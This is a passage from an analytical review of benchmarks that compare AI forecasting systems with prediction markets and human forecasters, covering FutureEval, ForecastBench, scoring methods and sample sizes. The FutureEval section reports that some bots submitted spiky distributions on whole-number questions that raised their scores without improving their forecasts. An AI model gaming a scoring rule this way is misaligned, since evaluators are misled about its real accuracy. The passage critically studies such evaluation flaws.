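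To find out why, Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash examine the 111 forecasts on which the models did worse than the market by more than 0.1. For each, it looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast and checked whether the models had seen it. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models hadn't received as to information they had misread. In most cases where the search missed a fact, either another search service had returned it or the model writing the queries had never looked for it.

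Some information never appeared in indexed text. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Traders had presumably been watching sales or streaming data.

Misreading was less common but could be striking. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be Yes only if exactly 226 ships passed through. Three of them still gave Yes a probability between 43% and 60%, while the market price was 6%.

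This diagnosis is plausible, but the three-to-one ratio is probably too high. The judge knew the outcomes, and someone who knows an outcome can easily find a fact that pointed to it and forget the facts that pointed the other way. Choosing forecasts where the market did much better also selects some cases where traders were lucky. A blind check would mix in forecasts where the models did better than the market and hide the outcomes from the judge.

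The choice of search service mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini's score ranged from 0.212 with Parallel to 0.255 with Serper, a spread of 0.043, while the four main models differed by at most 0.027 when given Tavily's results. Most of Gemini's spread is due to Serper, by far the cheapest of the four search services. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model but different search setups and found no clear winner. Even so, comparing two systems that run their own searches can't show which has the better model.

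ForecastGym gives competing models the same evidence, but it matches the models with the market only by date. Traders can read anything, including pages that the searches missed. The market's lead of about 0.04 therefore combines better information with better judgement. To separate the two, an evaluator could give the saved search results to skilled human forecasters and see whether they do better than the models. The first batch has only 150 questions, 109 of them on sport and culture, and covers two weeks, so it provides little evidence of how models compare with markets on a war or an election months away.

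### Hiding the human forecasts

In FutureEval, Metaculus instead lets people and AI systems do their own research on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak. It hides the human forecasts so that bots can't copy them. Developers enter bots in tournaments for prize money, and a team of Metaculus's Pro forecasters answers some of the same questions.

In the spring 2026 season, which ran from January to April, Metaculus released a question to the bots every two hours and gave them 90 minutes to answer. It scored 297 questions and 173 bots. Ten Pros forecast 100 questions drawn at random from the set, and 99 of these could be scored. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of those three days. The Pros' tournament was private, but they could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

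Both sides therefore faced the same deadline and the same rules. If a Pro answered on the first day and didn't update, the bots could have fresher news, by three days at most. Metaculus hid only its own human forecasts, so a bot with web access could still look up a Polymarket price on the same event. The developer ManticAI told Metaculus in 2025 that its bot drew on "external forecasts" as well as news and economic data. FutureEval tests whether a system is useful, but not whether it could do without other people's forecasts.

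Metaculus combines the forecasts on each side, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It selects the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. If it chose them by their results on the shared questions, the team would include bots that had merely been lucky there. The score on a question is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it).

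If the bots forecast a 60% chance of an event and the Pros forecast 70%, the bots score −15 if it happens and +29 if it doesn't. An average of zero means the two were equally accurate, and a negative average means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
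| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In Q2 2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did (for example, 57% instead of 70%). By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. Metaculus also held a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but its series of comparisons between bots and Pros has no figure for that season.

The improvement since 2025 is almost 19 points, about four times its standard error, which is too large to be luck in the choice of questions. A different mix of question types explains little of it. In Q2 2025 the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. With the spring 2026 mix, those scores would have averaged −18.7 instead of −20.0. The bots improved on all three types and were ahead on numeric questions, though there were very few of those.

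The bots' and Pros' forecasts on individual questions also moved closer together. Judging from the intervals, the standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. Better bots could explain this, since good forecasters tend to agree, but so could Pros using language models in their research. Metaculus notes that Pros do use them, so the human baseline may be improving along with the bots.

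The Spring 2026 results are too uncertain to show that bots have caught up with the Pros. The interval runs from a bot lead of more than 2 points to a Pro lead of almost 5. If the true gap is 1.25 points, it would take roughly 840 questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, which is more than eight seasons' worth at the current rate. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger.

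Metaculus also ranked Pros and bots individually on the shared questions, and nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, even though the teams nearly tied. The team result is the fairer comparison because an individual Pro's forecast already includes some of the benefit of a team. Each Pro could read what the other nine thought, while the bots worked alone.

The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding bots beyond ten made the score worse because the extra bots were weaker. Pooling all 173 would therefore have overstated how far the best AI systems were behind the Pros.

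Even with the same information, an AI system and a crowd may have different tools for submitting forecasts. On some questions whose answer had to be a whole number, bots could submit a distribution with a narrow spike at each whole number and no probability in between. This raised their scores without improving their forecasts, and people who had to draw a curve on a screen couldn't easily do it. When Metaculus discovers this problem, it now converts the question to a format that removes the advantage.

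The spring bots are already out of date, since nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, which is older than any of the OpenAI models in ForecastGym. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a summer tournament of 300 to 500 questions running through early September. A season with another hundred or so Pro questions can detect a large lead on either side but not a small one.

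### Pros or the community prediction?

FutureEval has two human baselines, Pro forecasts and the community prediction. Metaculus can afford Pro forecasts on only about 100 questions a season, but it has a community prediction for most questions on its main site.

Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks individual models that all use the same simple prompt. The scale is based on differences in log scores, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at zero. In June 2026 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 19.5. Two higher scores, 36.0 and 22.4, appear to belong to the Pros and the community prediction, respectively. This would match what Metaculus said in May, that the best model was about 16 points behind the Pros and that bots were approaching the community's accuracy.

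On that scale, a system that scored 25 would be better than the Metaculus crowd and clearly worse than the Pros, so a developer could truthfully describe it as either better or worse than human forecasters.

The 16-point gap on the leaderboard is consistent with the 1.25-point gap in the spring tournament. The leaderboard tests single models with a basic prompt, whereas the tournament team combined ten of the best custom-built bots. Metaculus's best simple bot came only 18th in spring. The leaderboard's human scores also cover every question that people and bots have shared since the first model entered, including those from seasons when the Pros were far ahead.

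The one direct test of a bot team against the crowd is in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025). Wilson and Bash copied 27 questions from a public Metaculus tournament and closed the copies to bots before the community prediction became visible in the tournament. They combined the public's latest forecasts without the usual recency weights. The crowd beat the bot team by 4.8 points, but there were too few questions for a reliable confidence interval. The Pros beat the bot team by 17.7 points that season, but on different questions, so the gap between the two leads is only a rough guide to how much harder the Pros are to beat than the crowd.

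Rankings in public tournaments are harder to interpret. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. But most entrants answered few questions, and among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, Metaculus also ranked the bot 33rd, in the bottom half. Custom-built systems can do much better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that a system from the developer Preseen had come third in the latest Cup, and judged people and AI systems to be statistically tied. That Cup had only about fifty questions, too few to show which of the leading entrants forecast best.

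The community prediction is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to use a system instead of a free public forecast, and the Pros' forecast is the right one for someone deciding whether to hire experts. Neither shows how a system compares with a market. ForecastGym's models trailed market prices in September 2026, months after the bot team had nearly caught up with the Pros, but the tests were too different to establish that markets are better than Pros. ForecastGym gave single models saved search results and tested them on short-term questions, mostly about sport and culture, while the FutureEval bots did their own research on a much wider range of subjects. To compare all three, an evaluator would have to record the market price, the Pros' forecast and the system's forecast on the same questions at the same deadline.

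## What does a ForecastBench market score measure?

ForecastBench scores AI systems, superforecasters and market prices on one scale. But the superforecasters answered a single set of questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered different ones. To compare them on market questions, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, measures how much better or worse each forecaster did than the market price. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published on 16 July 2026, the institute concluded that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. Readers need to know how the market score works to judge between the two.

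### How a round works

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and regularly updated data such as the conflict database ACLED, the economic series in FRED, Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, another public forecasting platform. The institute calls all four "markets", so a "market price" on ForecastBench is sometimes a Metaculus community prediction.

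The software picks the questions ten days before the forecasts are due. For each market question, it records the current price, known as the freeze value, which forecasters see alongside the question. Teams get the questions at midnight UTC on the due date and have until the end of that day to submit, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Each market question takes one forecast, while a dataset question can take up to eight, for dates between a week and ten years away.

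Results appear on three leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard ranks models given simple prompts, no tools and no market prices. The Tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search and teams of models, and its entrants can see the freeze values. New systems wait 50 days to join it so that enough of their questions can resolve. Until then, they appear on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. A system can therefore rank above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard before ForecastBench has scored it on any market questions.

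The overall Tournament score is a plain average of the market score and the dataset score. By August 2026, the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, and each set counted for half of their overall score.

### From the Brier score to the index

Plain Brier scores were good enough in 2024, when everyone answered the same questions. Once new models were answering new questions, a good score might only have meant that the questions were easy. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the difficulty adjustment that the institute introduced in October 2025. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each dataset question from how well everyone did on it, while the difficulty of a market question is the market's own Brier score.

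A pseudonymous analyst has reconstructed the remaining steps from ForecastBench's public code and data. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, with figures as of 11 August 2026. On the Tournament leaderboard, the calculation runs as follows:

1. For each resolved question, subtract the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, using the market price on the due date.
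2. Average these differences over all the forecaster's questions.
3. Add C, the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of resolved market questions.
4. Take the square root, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100.

In one line,

market score = 100 × (1 − √(C + average difference)).

Suppose the price on the due date is 40%, a system forecasts 60%, and the event happens. The system's Brier score is 0.16 and the market's is 0.36, so the difference is −0.20, which is negative because the system did better than the market. The first step subtracts the same amount from the score of everyone who answers the same questions, so it can't change their ranking. It matters only when the institute compares forecasters from different rounds.

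The last step produces the Brier Index, which the institute adopted in March 2026 because few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. A forecaster who always gave a probability of 70% to the outcome that then happened would have an index of 70. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. A forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% each time, but has an index of only 51.

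In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index equals the probability given to what happened, so it rewards claiming certainty. That incentive nearly disappears by about ten independent questions. ForecastBench also averages adjusted Brier scores before converting to the index, so both measures produce the same ranking.

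In August 2026, C was 0.0769. The table works through the last two steps for five forecasters.

| Forecaster | Average difference from the market | After adding C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price shown, ten days older | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |
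| 50% on everything | +0.1731 | 0.2500 | 50.0 |

The two copying scores differ because prices become more accurate as news arrives. On the 3,175 questions for which both prices are known, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the freeze value had a score of 0.0843.

Dominus treats 70.9 as the score for adding nothing, reasoning that no participant saw the due-date price. That is right for a model that gets only the prompt, but Tournament entrants can search the web on the day they submit, and Bastani and colleagues had already pointed out that models could do better by checking current prices. For a system with web access, 72.3 is the fairer baseline. In the 2024 design, Karger and colleagues filled in missing market forecasts with the due-date crowd forecast, so a model that skipped the market questions would have matched the market exactly. ForecastBench now fills gaps with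 50%, according to Dominus.

The anonymous source holds up fairly well when checked. The institute's own posts confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions and that the prices shown are usually about ten days old. The value of C in the institute's question files is also within 0.2% of the value implied by the superforecasters' published index.

### Why the superforecasters' score fell

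The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 by 10 August, although they hadn't made a forecast since July 2024 and their average difference from the market hadn't changed. The index fell because C changed, and C changed because the market did worse on the questions that resolved between those dates.

| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
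| Superforecasters' difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for copying the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

A change in C moves every forecaster's index without changing the ranking, but it alters the gaps between forecasters, which can mislead people who quote them. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* correctly gave the market scores as 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. These convert back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, which made the AI's error rate "about 50% larger". With August's C, the same two records would have given Brier scores of 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error only a third larger.

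The April comparison also left out a more informative baseline, which is copying the market price on the day forecasts were due. That would have scored 76.3, slightly better than the best AI system on the leaderboard at the time.

The average difference from the market avoids these problems, so it is a better choice than the index for comparing scores from different dates. The leaderboard's history also has a break on 4 March 2026, when the institute's data file switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the index, where higher is better, without changing the column names.

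### Superforecasters against the market

The 2024 human round lasted nine days. The institute recruited 39 superforecasters and gave each 20 random questions from a set of 200, with the option of answering more. It scored the median forecast on each question, which was based on eight people's forecasts on average and sometimes as few as three. By August 2026, 57 of the 90 market questions in the set had resolved. On those, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the due-date price.

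That is a 17% lower score than the market's, from people who had been shown an older price. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.0354 to −0.0016, barely excludes zero and was calculated as if the 57 questions were independent. The questions still open could change the result, and the ones that resolved within two years may not be typical of the rest.

The superforecasters' question set included the freeze value for all 90 market questions, and their written reasons show that some of them used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score therefore measures what a small group of good forecasters can add to a market price, as does the score of an AI system that has seen the price.

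### Has any AI system beaten the price?

Dominus compared 527 entries with the due-date price. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions, which the test resampled 2,000 times to estimate how much the entry's average difference from the market could vary by chance. Because a few entries will look good by chance in so many tests, Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that at most about 5% of flagged entries are expected to be flukes. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

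The 442 are out of 527 entries from all of ForecastBench's published forecast files, which probably include many runs of older models that were never given a price. On the Tournament leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no better than a copy of the price shown, and 239 (88%) scored no better than a copy of the due-date price. These are still poor results, since developers could have submitted the price and ranked above most entries.

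No entry has a proven edge over the market price, but the test would not have detected a modest one. To pass the correction alone, an entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001. The test used 2,000 resamples, which can't produce a p-value below 0.0005, so no entry could have passed alone, however good it was. Cassi's p-value was 0.004. Even with unlimited resamples, Cassi would have needed an edge of roughly 0.033 to pass, given how much its score varies between questions. That is 43% of the market's Brier score.

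Only Cassi and the superforecasters passed without the correction. Dominus argues that testing these two uncorrected is fair because other people had already named them. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard before any of the questions resolved. The argument doesn't work for Cassi, because the institute singled it out in July for doing so well on the same leaderboard, and most of the outcomes behind its July score presumably also counted in August. The correction is meant to prevent the mistake of testing a leader on the data that put it in the lead.

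*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different statistic. Across 25 rounds, models added almost no information to the market price, while the 2024 superforecasters clearly added some. The superforecaster result relies on the same single round of human forecasts, so it does not independently confirm their edge.

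### What seeing the price is worth

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price (the "freeze value") in the prompt. Across 30 such pairs, including the price raised a model's index by a median of 15.7 points, and the index rose in 29 of them.

Without the market price, the models' median index was 51.5, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. With the price, the median was 68.1 (a Brier score of roughly 0.102). The models would have scored 70.9 (roughly 0.085) by repeating the price, so their adjustments made it worse on average.

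These runs had no web search, so the price was also the models' only source of recent news. If a minister had resigned a month earlier, the model could infer this from a price of 99%. The 15.7 points therefore reflect both the crowd's judgement and news from after the model's training data ended. A system that can read the news should gain less from seeing the price.

Some models did little more than repeat the market price they were shown. In the October 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any language model, even though developers had released several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. On the Baseline leaderboard, where models can't see prices, market scores improved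 by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 where models can see them.

It is now harder to tell which entries copy market prices. Dominus counted how often leading Tournament entries came within half a percentage point of a market price, and found shares as high as 67%. But about half of all market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasts can easily match. For example, two forecasters working independently could easily both say 1% when asked whether people will land on Mars by next summer. A high share of near-matches is a reason to ask the developer how the system works, but it isn't enough to establish whether the system copies prices.

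Cassi's developers, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describe an earlier version of their system in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. It wrote its own search queries, read the results and had several models make forecasts. Another model analysed their reasoning and produced a single forecast. On market questions, if this forecast was far from the market price, a language model reviewed it and could change it.

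This last step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01 Brier points. That figure seems to be for the overall score, half of which comes from dataset questions that the step doesn't affect, so the gain on market questions was probably nearly 0.02. That is almost as large as the 0.022 lead that Cassi's newer system had over the market in August. The two figures come from different versions of the system, so subtracting one from the other isn't valid, but the comparison suggests that a good part of Cassi's lead comes from deferring to the crowd at the right times. This is useful to anyone who wants the best available forecast, but it can't help on a question that has no market.

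### The case for parity

In its July statement, the institute described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Tournament leaderboard. A test of the hypothesis that Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A large p-value means only that the data don't show a difference in accuracy, which can happen because the forecasters are equally good or because there are too few data. The institute said that its results fit parity better than an AI lead, and warned that its comparison with 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time".

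The institute also reported that Cassi had become the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By August the lead was one index point, or 0.0047 in adjusted Brier score. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that lead, more than twice its size. If the true gap is 0.0047, both sides would need to answer about 28 times as many questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error.

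The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but three of them had fallen back below by mid-April. Good Judgment called this noise, which was fair at the time. Seventeen submissions were above the superforecasters by July.

All this came earlier than most people had predicted. In March 2026 the institute's trend line projected parity in May 2027. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Some superforecasters expected an early date for reasons that had little to do with skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who thought that, with enough entries, some entry would eventually beat the mark "by chance".

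### A common opponent from two different years

On market questions, superforecasters competed against the market of July 2024 and Cassi against the market of 2026, so equal scores mean equal skill only if the market was equally hard to beat both times. Neither side has discussed this assumption much.

A forecaster's expected edge is the market's squared error minus the forecaster's own, both measured from the true probabilities. A forecaster whose squared error averages 0.02 has an edge of 0.02 against a market whose squared error is 0.04. If the market's squared error falls to 0.02, the same forecaster has no edge. Real-money trading has grown a great deal since 2024. If that made prices more accurate, ForecastBench understates how good the newer systems are. A change in the mix of platforms could have the opposite effect, for example if later rounds contained more questions from thinly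 traded markets.

Dominus tested one version of this worry, that the superforecasters' questions had a favorable mix of market prices. Entries tended to do better relative to the market when the price was close to 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%, and the difference was twice the size of the superforecasters' edge, so a question set with many uncertain prices could make any forecaster look better. But reweighting the superforecasters' set to match the whole pool changed their average difference from the market only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix of prices doesn't explain their edge. The test doesn't show whether prices at the same level had become more accurate by 2026.

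### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts made once, in July 2024. The complaint is correct, and the institute lists this limitation first among its own caveats. It is a good reason to doubt that the ranking would hold against superforecasters today, who could use newer information and better AI tools.

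Good Judgment's further claim that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating" is only half right. About midway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues moved the participants into a group stage, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. Paying clients still get much more than this, because Good Judgment normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question, and they update as news comes in. The 2024 round is a reasonable measure of what eight superforecasters can do in a few days, but it probably underestimates what a full team can do over months.

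A third objection is that many market questions don't need much judgement. Good Judgment's examples are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Both come from the institute's own list of examples. The institute had argued that market questions are the better test because they often concern novel events, but no one in the dispute has published a count of how many do. A market score for geopolitical questions alone would be more useful to Good Judgment's clients, though it would be based on even fewer questions.

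Good Judgment's version of the copying charge has weaknesses. The 0.994 correlation is for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which isn't among the systems the institute credits with parity. Good Judgment says that whether the top systems forecast independently of market prices is "entirely unexplored", but the institute had described Cassi's use of prices and measured the gain from it six months earlier. The superforecasters also had access to the prices.

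As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanations listed market trackers among its main sources. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a cut a 100% chance and the market was in the low 90s. Against a market price of 92%, a correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. There have also been only about a dozen decisions since November 2024, too few to rank any forecaster.

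Good Judgment sells superforecasts to companies and governments, so it loses business if clients come to believe that software is as good. This interest is a reason to give little weight to claims that outsiders can't check, such as its remark that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, a sample it admits is small. It doesn't make Good Judgment's arguments wrong, and the most important one concerns a limitation that the institute admits. AI forecasting companies have the opposite interest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of those companies, Preseen, withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

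Competitions with current human forecasts are better evidence than either side's interests, and they support the institute's claim of parity. Good Judgment said that Metaculus's Pros led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition, but that margin has nearly disappeared. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros beat the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in spring and 20 a year earlier. A lead that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The competition used Metaculus Pros rather than superforecasters, and its questions were short-term, so the result supports parity but doesn't prove it for ForecastBench.

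### The next human round

The institute said in July that it would run a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that require more than a yes-or-no probability. It doesn't appear to have published results from that round by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench.

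If superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, the comparison will no longer depend on how hard the market was to beat in two different years. It will also be more precise, because subtracting one forecaster's score from another's cancels out surprises that hurt everyone. Good Judgment objects that the results of one more round would also become outdated, and would prefer an ongoing competition in which people update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers.

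The institute could improve the round with little effort by asking every forecaster for two probabilities, one before seeing the market price and one after. The first would show how well people and AI systems forecast on their own, and the difference between the two would show how they respond to the price. Dominus suggests an even easier change, drawing a line on the leaderboard at the score for copying the price so that readers can see which entries are above it.

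## How can a forecaster show that it adds to the market price?

Drawing a line on a leaderboard at the score earned by copying the market price would show which entries beat the market. It wouldn't change their order, because each system's edge is the market's average Brier score minus its own, and the market's average is the same for every system scored on the same questions.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a preprint from June 2026, gives an example from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. The market price scored 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt. Of the top 15 entries, 14 had been given the market price, including the best, a version of GPT-4o that scored 0.100.

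A forecaster that nearly copies a good market price will usually rank high. Suppose market prices typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the market's expected Brier score. System A copies the price with random errors of 3 points, so its combined error adds 0.0109. System B does its own research without seeing the price and misses by 15 points, which adds 0.0225. A ranks well above B, although A adds no information to the price and B may have found something that traders missed.

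The edge is still worth publishing, because its sign shows whether a system did better than the market and because the edge helps to compare systems that answered different questions.

### How many questions does an edge take?

Suppose the market price is 60% and a system correctly forecasts 70%. If the event happens, the system's Brier score is better than the market's by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). If it doesn't, the system's score is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The expected gain is

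0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

Results on single questions vary much more than this. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that, for a true probability q, a forecast p and a price b, the standard deviation of the gain is

2 × |p − b| × √(q(1 − q)),

which is 0.092 here. Averaging over n independent questions divides this by √n, so the expected gain reaches two standard errors when n = (2 × 0.092/0.01)², or about 340 questions.

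With 340 questions, the system has only about a 50% chance of showing an edge that large, because luck will push the result below its expected value about half the time. It needs about 520 questions for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table shows how these numbers depend on the size of the disagreement, assuming that each event has a true probability of 70% and the system always forecasts 70%.

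| Market price | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Questions for two standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.0025 | 0.046 | 1,340 | 2,080 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.092 | 340 | 520 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.183 | 84 | 130 |

Halving the disagreement between a system and the market quadruples the number of questions needed to show that the system adds to the market price. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, the standard error grows as the system departs further from the market, although they write at one point that it shrinks. The expected gain grows faster than the standard error as long as the system is right.

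The Foresight Arena benchmark had too few questions to show whether its best model's edge was real. From January to April 2026, five language models forecast about 350 high-volume Polymarket questions, with access to web search, the current price and its recent history. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an edge of 0.0049 and a standard error of 0.0036 (p = 0.18). Two other models had slightly smaller positive edges, and two had negative ones. If Claude's true edge is 0.0049, it would take about 760 equally noisy questions to put it two standard errors above zero.

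Claude's largest edge was 0.0148, on cryptocurrency questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that models could read breaking news on these questions before the price fully reflected it. None of the five models beat the market on geopolitics. With at most 84 questions in each subject, either result could be luck.

All these figures assume independent questions. If questions come in groups of m, and the gains within a group have a correlation of r, the required number rises by a factor of

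1 + (m − 1)r.

With five contracts on each election and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 340 questions become about 1,000.

The same problem arises when a benchmark includes one market several times. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater on 1,610 questions, which came from 322 markets at five dates each. The five forecasts on a market share one outcome, so if neither the price nor the forecast moved much between dates, the set contains little more information than 322 questions would.

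On this set, the market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. The reported p-value for the difference is 0.057, from a method that resampled the 1,610 questions as if they were independent. That assumption probably overstates the evidence that the market was better.

### Does mixing the forecast with the price help?

A system that trails the market can still improve on it as part of a mixture. Suppose an evaluator gives the forecast a weight of w and the price a weight of 1 − w. The Brier score of the mixture is then

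w × forecast's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared difference between the forecast and the price. The last term is the benefit from disagreement.

A forecaster can disagree with the market price without adding to it. System A, the noisy copy, differs from the price only by random errors, so its expected score is worse than the market's by exactly D, and no mixture of A and the price has a better expected score than the price alone. System B ranks below A, but if its errors are independent of the market's, a mixture with 31% of the weight on B and the rest on the price has an avoidable error of 0.0069, compared with 0.0100 for the price alone.

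Alur and colleagues' system resembles B. Ten agents separately search the news and make forecasts, and a supervising model runs further searches to settle their disagreements. The last step pushes the forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by 1.73, which turns 60% into 67%.

On the 322 markets, the best mixture gave this system a weight of 0.33 and the price 0.67. It scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone. By the formula above, the system and the market typically differed by about 21 points, so the system wasn't just copying the price. The 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, though it may be too narrow if its calculation also treats the five dates as independent.

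Some of the improvement could come from correcting the price instead of adding information. If prices are too close to 50%, as Le found for political contracts, mixing in sharper forecasts will help even if they add no new information. To check this, an evaluator can use other questions to recalibrate the price, then test whether the mixture beats the recalibrated price.

Alur and colleagues also ran their system with and without the price on 76 ForecastBench market questions. They blocked prediction-market sites so the system couldn't look up a price they hadn't supplied.

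| Forecaster | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model that runs its own searches | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |

The second row is the most encouraging result because the system beat the market without seeing the price. The market beat the model without search, which suggests that much of the information in a price is recent news that a good search can partly supply.

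There are two reasons for caution. The system may have used news published after the market price was recorded, since prices on ForecastBench are usually about ten days old. Also, only 57 market questions in this ForecastBench set had resolved by August 2026, so at least 19 of the 76 apparently had no outcome when the paper came out. ForecastBench's method at the time was to score such questions against later crowd forecasts.

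On these 76 questions, the best mixture gave the price a weight of only 0.14 and scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to the system's forecasts. But the mixture appears to have used forecasts that already took the price into account, since their score was 0.075. In the table, the system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it. Anyone testing a mixture should therefore use forecasts made without the price.

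In August 2025, Alur and colleagues avoided leakage altogether in a small live test by recording forecasts on open markets, again without showing the system any prices. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than always forecasting 50%. The 0.011 lead over the market is too small to distinguish from luck in 64 markets. If the system and the market differed as much as they had on the earlier 322, a lead of this size would need roughly 650 independent markets to reach two standard errors.

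### Incremental log-likelihood

Another way to measure what a forecast adds is to fit two formulas to the outcomes. The first predicts each outcome from the price alone:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the price.

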